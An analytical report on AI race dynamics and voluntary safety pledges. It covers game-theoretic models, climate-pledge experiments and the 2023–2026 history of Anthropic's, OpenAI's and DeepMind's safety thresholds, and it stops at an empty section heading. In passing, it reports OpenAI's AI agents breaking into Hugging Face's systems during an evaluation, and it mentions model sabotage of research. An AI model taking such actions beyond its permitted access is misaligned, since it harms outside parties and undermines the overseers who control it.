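| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
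|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model. Whether private or public information is safer varies. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. But public information is safer in the third row, where enmity is low and skill matters little.

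Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two states. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability:

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*md*</sup>)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 percent when it is 6, and 99 percent when it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more.

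Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In their illustration, with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public information becomes riskier at *m* = 6. That exact number deserves little weight because, for the same values, the formulas without luck give a risk of about 49 percent with either public or private information.

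They also consider races in which the loser's carelessness, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its rival may undo its efforts. If both states' safety levels count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each cuts its safety level by 45 percent unless it was already choosing the maximum.

The historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues are less convincing. In October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials believed they were behind but had no proof of how far, and they rushed to build missiles of their own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the rush might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its claims. But the Soviet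 Union also launched Sputnik in October 1957, in full public view, and the United States sped up its satellite program. The researchers attribute the difference to the two countries being close in the space race. Such gaps are easier to judge afterward than they were in 1957.

Neither model includes a pledge, but both complicate the case for verification. Inspectors who confirm that a rival has paused may also discover that it is only a month behind, and in a decisive race that knowledge could make the pause harder to keep.

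### Sanctions only for those who sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers choose whether to make a pledge. Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds and share a market worth 4 per round. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost it 1, or skip them and work 1.5 times as fast. A developer that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

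Two developers that skip precautions earn more than two careful ones if the risk of disaster is below one-third, because their greater speed makes up for the danger. Above one-third, two careful developers earn more, but careless developers still tend to displace careful ones until the risk exceeds about 78 percent.

In this evolutionary model, 100 developers tend to copy whoever is earning more rather than work out their best strategy in advance. Occasionally, one tries a different strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how common each strategy is in the long run.

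Before a race, the two developers can agree to take precautions throughout. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, as in an assurance contract. If one breaks it, the other can give up 0.3 or 1 of its own speed to reduce the violator's speed by 1. In another version, an outside institution punishes violators. A developer that refuses to sign can skip precautions without being punished.

| Risk of disaster | Most common strategy |
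|---|---|
| Low | Refuse to sign, and skip precautions |
| Intermediate | Sign, comply, and punish cheats |
| High | Take precautions without signing |

Developers who refuse to sign gain no advantage over those who do, because signers also skip precautions when their rival won't agree. Han and colleagues compare this arrangement with a system that punishes all unsafe development. When punishment is effective and barely slows the punisher, that system also suppresses unsafe development where the risk is low, which they call over-regulation. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the developer being punished, voluntary agreements lead to less unsafe development than the punishment system does at intermediate risks, though some developers sign and then cheat.

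Whether a rule counts as "over-regulation" depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In this model, a 30 percent risk is acceptable because the only loss is the careless developer's own earnings. If a disaster also hurt its rival or the public, letting developers refuse to sign would be much harder to defend. The model also assumes that each developer can see whether its partner cheated in the previous round, which may be the hardest thing to find out about real AI developers.

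### When a leader has a reason to wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention so that safety work could catch up. It followed a call by the head of Anthropic for AI companies to do this. In the model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold advances steadily at less than full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

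Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits grow 10 percent a year if both race, and 5 percent if both keep pace with a safety threshold that advances at half of full speed. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, keeping pace with the threshold is worth more to them when that risk is above about 5 percent a year.

Even then, firms may race. A firm that is level with a racing rival gains nothing by stopping, because the rival will cross the threshold on its own. A firm with a clear lead, however, can reduce the risk by waiting for the threshold to catch up, because its own capability determines the danger.

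Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing together. When it is high, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not, because a leader would rather wait. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. Faster safety progress and greater patience favor pacing. But even if safety advanced almost as fast as capabilities could, racing would remain an equilibrium when the risk is low enough.

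A pledge is probably most useful in the middle range, where each firm would pace if it expected the other to. At lower risks, something outside the model would have to enforce the pledge. These ranges reflect only the firms' lost profits, so the firms may accept risks that the public would find intolerable.

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. If the threshold advances at half of full speed and a firm can hide its work for six months, it can secretly build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. The longer a firm can hide its work, the more attractive cheating becomes. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint in this model, whereas in the earlier models revealing a close race can increase risk. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, while the teams in the earlier models choose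 their safety level once.

### Pledges when the danger point is known

Researchers have tested pledges on people mostly in experiments about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member, including the giver. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

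The students first proposed a target for the group and each pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, they decided what to give. If all ten gave 15 chips, each would finish with €32.50, including a starting fund of €20, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything.

In some groups the size of the loss was uncertain, and could be anything from €10 to €20. In others the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. A computerized spinning wheel settled these amounts after the students had made their choices. Each version had ten groups:

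| What was uncertain | Average pledge per student | Average contribution per student | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 |
| Chips needed | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 |

When the students knew how many chips they needed, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. When they didn't know, they pledged slightly more on average, but at least three-quarters gave less than they had pledged. Sixteen of the 20 groups that didn't know the number gave so little that they were certain to lose. The other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

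The arithmetic explains most of this. A student who knows that the group needs 150 chips, and expects the others to give 135, can spend €6 on the last 15 or lose €15. Her promise is easy to believe because breaking it would cost her more than keeping it. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip reduces the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. The chip costs her €1 and is worth about €0.15 to her, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment she receives for it, though it is worth €2 to the group.

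In this game, buying an expensive chip would be worth it to the buyer only if the possible requirements spanned less than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested for a similar dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behavior was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it, as their theory predicted. A small reduction in uncertainty may therefore change behavior a lot near the line but hardly at all far from it.

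Two groups failed even though they knew the requirement, each because one student gave much less than he or she had pledged. The other nine students in each group couldn't make up the difference because everyone gave at the same time.

### Students who grade each other

Under the Paris Agreement, countries make their own pledges and review one another's progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a simple version of this with 195 students in groups of five. Each student had 20 chips to give, five costing €0.10 each and fifteen costing €1 each. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member was certain to lose €20. The risk of this loss fell steadily as the group gave more, reaching zero at all 100 chips. Each student would be left with €24 if everyone gave all their chips and €14.50 if no one gave any.

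The students chose a target, made pledges and then gave chips in two stages. In three of the four versions they also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as in German schools. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Grading raised targets and pledges, but it had little effect on contributions when it took place before the first contributions or between the two stages. Contributions rose most when students knew that grades would come at the end. In that version they were 19 percent higher than without grades, and the average risk of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. However, with only ten groups in the version with final grades and ten in the version without grades, the difference was borderline statistically significant.

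Students could learn something about one another from pledges, but mainly from low ones. Those who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. Students rewarded high pledges when they graded one another right after pledging, but when they graded at the end, those who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contribution.

Only 11 of the 39 groups gave at least 75 chips, enough for a better than even chance of avoiding the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 successful groups had one free rider among their 55 members, while the six worst groups averaged 1.7 each. Free riders lowered the total by more than their own missing chips, because others responded by giving less in the second stage.

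### From students to AI companies

Students in these experiments lost little by being more generous than others. They paid for their chips, but a free rider didn't take their customers or gain power over them. An AI developer that pauses alone may fall behind permanently, which is why its payoff in the pause example is −4. For this reason, the climate results probably overstate how well pledges would restrain AI developers.

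In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the experiment. Early choices, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, so a taste for risk was not the only cause. A pledge made while two companies are level may therefore be a poor guide to what either will do once it is losing. The experiment is less informative about shared catastrophes, because each player's risk was private.

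Having only a few companies should help. In the 2012 game, an expensive chip was worth ten times as much to the group as to the student who gave it. Among three equal companies, the corresponding ratio would be only three to one. But if most of the harm from an AI disaster fell on people outside the industry, the companies could cooperate perfectly with each other and still take too much risk.

The students also knew far more about one another than AI companies do. They all had the same chips and eventually saw exactly what everyone had given. Companies may not know how much a pause would hurt a rival, and they can't easily compare one company's delay with another's extra testing. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that countries' climate pledges are already hard to compare because they are expressed in different units.

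No one knows the odds of an AI disaster at each level of capability. The threshold for disaster may also move as safety research advances or as developers find new uses for existing models. In experiments, students who knew the exact odds still broke most of their pledges when the range of possible thresholds was wide, so it would be surprising if companies did better with a moving threshold and no agreed odds.

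Several AI developers have written precise thresholds into their pledges, but that doesn't make the danger itself any more certain. The students who knew the requirement kept their promises because they would lose €15 if they fell a few chips short, whereas a developer that slightly exceeds a threshold it chose itself may lose nothing.

A penalty can deter free riding by adding the loss that is otherwise missing. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country would lose more from the trade restrictions than it would gain by free riding, it wants to join, provided it expects the others to join too.

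## What became of the safety thresholds AI developers set for themselves?

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop if its models reached certain levels of capability before its safeguards were ready. It didn't yet know whether competitors would do the same. Other developers soon published their own thresholds. By 2026, the developers could see much more of one another's conduct, and Anthropic had rewritten its promise.

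### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

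This resembles the earlier pledge to pause whatever the rival does, which is worth making only if the rival is likely enough to be a reciprocator. Anthropic hoped that its own pledge would make that more likely. In announcing its revised policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled expecting a "race to the top" in which other companies would adopt similar rules. It also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company.

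The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its extra contribution to the danger would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic added this exception more than a year before it dropped the promise.

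### What happened at the thresholds

In its first year under the policy, Anthropic had only small lapses, which it records on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. But it responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly because rushing had made the tests worse. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a developer can resolve a violation by changing the rule.

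A more serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that its models were dangerous enough to require them. The safeguards included tighter security against theft, as well as classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic, the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

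Anthropic chose caution, which is some evidence that the pledge worked. But it describes the costs as "reasonable", so we can't tell from this episode what it would have done if compliance had threatened the business. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had also made the pledge somewhat easier to keep by narrowing the security standard. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the company had to stop, and the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders.

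By February 2026, Anthropic was having similar trouble with a threshold for AI systems that can do AI research. It concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous version. Uncertainty about the threshold led to more disclosure in this case, whereas students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments mostly broke their pledges when they didn't know where the danger began. The two cases aren't a close match, because writing a report costs a company much less than halting its next model.

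### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Two weeks later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic said that the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher capability levels. For example, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

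Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. An executive told *TIME*, Semafor reports, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than having the company tie itself to the mast, as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

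Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while reckless ones moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what it expected from its competitors, before any of them had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. In the terms used earlier, the pledge was not durable enough to last until the ex post stage. Anthropic had learned enough about its rivals to doubt that they were reciprocators, and nothing stopped it from abandoning the pledge because of that doubt.

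### A pledge that depends on the rivals

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate large amounts of research should make a strong argument that even states could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't promise to meet that standard by itself. It promises to delay only in two situations, and to make an effort in a third:

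| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk |
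| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could do something like compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

These conditional commitments protect Anthropic from pausing while a racer carries on, but they also reverse the default when the company doesn't know enough about its rivals. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing, but version 3.0 requires it to stop only if it has strong evidence about them. Anthropic expects that it will often lack that evidence and have to use its judgment.

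The second condition is particularly hard to meet. Suppose Anthropic has three careful competitors at the frontier, each with a 70 percent chance of being able to prove that it is careful. If these chances are independent, there is only a 34 percent chance that all three can prove it. If even one competitor is a racer, the condition fails.

Two developers that both adopted only the second condition could also end up waiting for each other, like two reciprocators that have both started overfishing. Each could go ahead until the other had strong safeguards in place. Anthropic partly avoids this by also planning safeguards that don't depend on anyone else, but it doesn't promise to delay if it fails to finish them in time.

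In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the earlier promises and saw the change as a betrayal. He asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In a follow-up, he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

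The criticism about reliance seems right. A promise to pause was most valuable to people who couldn't see inside the company, and they now have less reason to believe the next one. But if Anthropic no longer intended to keep its pledge, leaving it in place would have been worse than openly revising it, since rivals and governments might have counted on a pause that never came. Still, the company could have kept a stronger default, such as a promise to stop at a threshold unless it could show that a competitor was close behind with weaker safeguards. That would have let it respond to less cautious competitors while bearing the burden of proof.

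### After the rewrite

Anthropic has carried out many of the smaller promises in the new policy. It published an initial risk assessment in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. It also aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished this system in October 2026.

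Anthropic calls such goals "not hard commitments" and chooses ones it thinks it can achieve. Some are also easy to drop. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company will explain why if it decides not to publish its framework on the pace of development. A good record on these goals shows that Anthropic is organized and fairly open, but is little evidence of whether the company would give up a lead.

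Anthropic has kept adjusting its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and that the policy's research threshold referred to the speed of AI progress rather than the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4, dated July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to its filing with the US securities regulator, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the safety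 document covers a single model and the announcement covers the company's research as a whole. The same month, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) described an outside analysis that found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The threshold instead uses the average pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

Less than three weeks after the filing, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company used the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up systems that better protect its models from theft. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.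 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called in September for a slower pace across the industry, wrote of "costly delays".

The training delay may be an example of restraint that the pledge didn't force. Amodei described it as a proactive step, not a response to a security or safety risk, and version 3.0 doesn't require a pause simply because the company has met the threshold. It would require one if Anthropic also had clear evidence that it was well ahead and could not yet show that catastrophic risk was contained.

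Anthropic's six-week pause may also have hurt the company less than it appears to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A competitor could still use those six weeks to catch up. But if investors reward companies for pausing, a racer also has a reason to announce a pause, and rivals learn less from seeing one.

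### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It expected to work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

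This commitment is meant to depend on a rival's type. OpenAI would help a careful rival but keep competing with a careless one. Unless rivals can prove their types, however, any that might benefit from OpenAI's help will claim to be careful, which is the same problem the charging-plug company faced.

OpenAI also has the opposite incentive, because it decides whether a rival project is value-aligned and would have to abandon its own attempt if it said yes. Even an honest company could find reasons to doubt a competitor's values in that position. The rival's odds of success are no easier to judge. Suppose OpenAI thinks a rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, while the rival's critics say 40 percent. A modest disagreement about a forecast would then decide whether OpenAI has to stop its own work.

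The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not formally withdrawn its pledge to step aside and help a rival. But it left the pledge out of a new statement of principles published that April, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The statement describes the company as "a much larger force in the world" than it used to be, and in it the chief executive, Sam Altman, argues for sharing AGI broadly so that nobody holds it alone. Neither document specifies how a rival could qualify for help, so rivals seem unlikely to plan around the pledge even if it still stands.

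### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI's more practical thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, which sets two main levels. A model that reaches High capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards strict enough for that level. Under the framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, with oversight from a board committee.

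The 2025 revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit that it is making an adjustment, conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

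Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its trigger is at least easier to observe than the charter's, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model. The clause also gives OpenAI some protection against being the only developer to hold back, but it is unlikely to deter a racer, which loses little if OpenAI becomes less careful.

Even together, the conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival's safeguards stop 20 percent of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could cut its own from 90 percent to 25 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it can fail when several companies apply it separately. If five developers each relaxed their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each could call its own contribution small, but together they would add about 2.5 points.

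This framework may change. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules as a result.

Google DeepMind had written a similar condition into its rules two months before OpenAI did. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, the company promises to prepare a response that includes security measures and limits on deployment. But it presents some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them. It also says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

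The case for making a safety commitment depend on what rivals do is strongest for security. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a less careful company, Google does little to protect society by guarding its own more closely. The case is weaker for other precautions, because a developer that catches its own model sabotaging research has prevented some harm even if no competitor looks for the same problem. A company can therefore reasonably make some duties depend on what its rivals do, but it should be able to say which ones and why.

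### The limits on Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the clearest case of a developer reaching a severe threshold and then accepting delays. On August 7, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unfinished model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further delays that summer. For two weeks, the company stopped some of the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

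On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model two days later, but the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI was therefore withholding capabilities that many customers would have paid for.

This goes well beyond publishing a report, and the action matched the danger the threshold was meant to measure. But it is weaker evidence about pledges than it might seem. OpenAI had discovered in July that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face, so it had strong reasons to tighten its controls even without a framework. The promise to halt development at the Critical level also allowed a release less than four weeks after the first warning, because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are good enough.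 The company plans to widen access and relax some cyber restrictions over time.

Even so, a threshold chosen in advance probably made the decision easier. Managers who wanted to restrict the model didn't have to invent a standard during an emergency, and anyone who wanted to release it unchanged would have had to argue against the company's own published rules. Anthropic similarly says of ASL-3 that its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers. Both accounts describe influence inside a company, which is easier to achieve than influence over a competitor.

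### How well companies kept their joint promises

In July 2023, seven developers also jointly made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies with a detailed checklist, using only information the companies had made public.

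The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, so the low average was mainly due to the companies that scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its word. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But the distinction may not matter much to a rival deciding whether to pause, since it can't count on safeguards it can't see.

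In May 2024, 16 companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Taken literally, that promise makes no exception for cases where rivals are careless, so it is hard to reconcile with the conditions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put in their own policies. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it has plenty of room to avoid an outright breach.

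*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) used 65 criteria drawn from industries where accidents can be deadly to grade the 12 frameworks that companies published after the summit. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The low scores partly reflect a demanding test, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was that frameworks did not specify the capability level at which the company would pause development, which is the part a competitor would most need to know.

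The two sets of scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for public signs that companies had kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues judged the quality of the published plans. A company could follow a vague plan perfectly or fall slightly short of a strict one. Neither study was designed to test how companies would have behaved without a pledge.

### When a kept pledge changes nothing

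Suppose two developers each promise to test a new model for ten weeks. The first was already planning ten weeks of tests and completes them. The second was planning two weeks and, after making the promise, manages seven. The second developer's pledge added five weeks of testing and the first's added none, yet a study of compliance would rank the first higher because it kept its word. That ranking would mislead anyone who wanted to know what pledges achieve.

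Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards may be partly like the first developer's tests. The company dropped its general promise to pause in 2026 but still plans to maintain or improve these safeguards whatever its competitors do, which suggests it now considers them worth having for their own sake. They may have become easy to maintain only because the original pledge pushed the company to develop them. In that case, the pledge did change something, but the later years of compliance are weak evidence of its strength.

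A threshold can also have no effect because the developer never faces the difficult choice. For more than two years, Anthropic kept its promise to pause but never had to stand still while a reckless rival overtook it. Competitors can therefore learn little from that period about whether Anthropic would have paused under those conditions.

Even when a developer does something costly that it wouldn't otherwise have done, a competitor can cancel the benefit. Suppose 100 criminals would use Astra's advanced cyber features if they could. If no other model is as capable, OpenAI's limits on Astra stop all of them. If a rival offers an equally capable model without limits and 80 of them switch to it, the limits stop only 20, while OpenAI still loses paying customers. Restrictions therefore do the most good while a developer is ahead, which is also when Anthropic's new policy requires the most of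 the company.

The pledges could make up for this if they changed what rivals did, and the evidence for that is mildly encouraging. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since introduced similar protections against biological weapons. But the British government was also asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence. Its competitors also mainly copied the practice of setting thresholds and testing for them, which a company can adopt without falling behind its rivals.

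## What stops a developer from dropping its pledge?

Anthropic paid no fine and broke no contract when it dropped its general promise to pause. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways national leaders can make their intentions more believable. A leader *ties her hands* by setting up a penalty that she will face only if she backs down, as when she makes a public promise that voters would punish her for breaking. She *sinks costs* by taking on an immediate expense, such as mobilizing troops, that she can't recover whatever she does next.

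Suppose a developer wants its rival to join a long pause, and the rival will join only if it thinks the developer is a reciprocator. A reciprocator gains 3 from a joint pause. A racer gains 5 by pretending to pause while the rival pauses. Without trust, both race and earn 0.

If the rival trusts any developer that spends 2 up front, a reciprocator ends up with 1 and a racer with 3. Both will spend it, so the rival can't tell from the spending which type it faces. Requiring more doesn't help, because any amount large enough to deter the racer would also deter the reciprocator.

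A penalty for cheating works better. With a penalty of 6, a racer that cheats ends up with −1, while a reciprocator keeps its word and earns 3. But someone has to catch the cheats, and if inspectors miss half of them, the penalty has to be more than 10.

A sunk cost can still reveal a developer's type if it hurts a racer more than a careful developer. A six-week delay to improve security might reduce a careful developer's payoff by only 1, because it wanted the improvements anyway, but reduce a racer's by 6. The rival could then trust a developer that delayed. But the developer loses nothing more by changing course after the delay, so sinking costs can influence the rival but not bind the developer. Tying hands can do both, and it makes a pledge durable if the penalty for breaking it still outweighs the temptation to do so once the developer knows its rival's type.

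In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model doesn't explain.

### Promises in front of an audience

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter's central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

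The letter, which didn't commit either company to slow down, showed at most that many of the people who build these systems would care if their employers broke a promise to do so. Employees are one of the groups that could punish a company for breaking its pledge, since they can resign or go to a competitor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite such practices mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

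Employees haven't imposed much of a penalty on Anthropic for disappointing them, however. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before it went public in November. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The offering still raised $81 billion, making it the largest on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

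### Letting outsiders in

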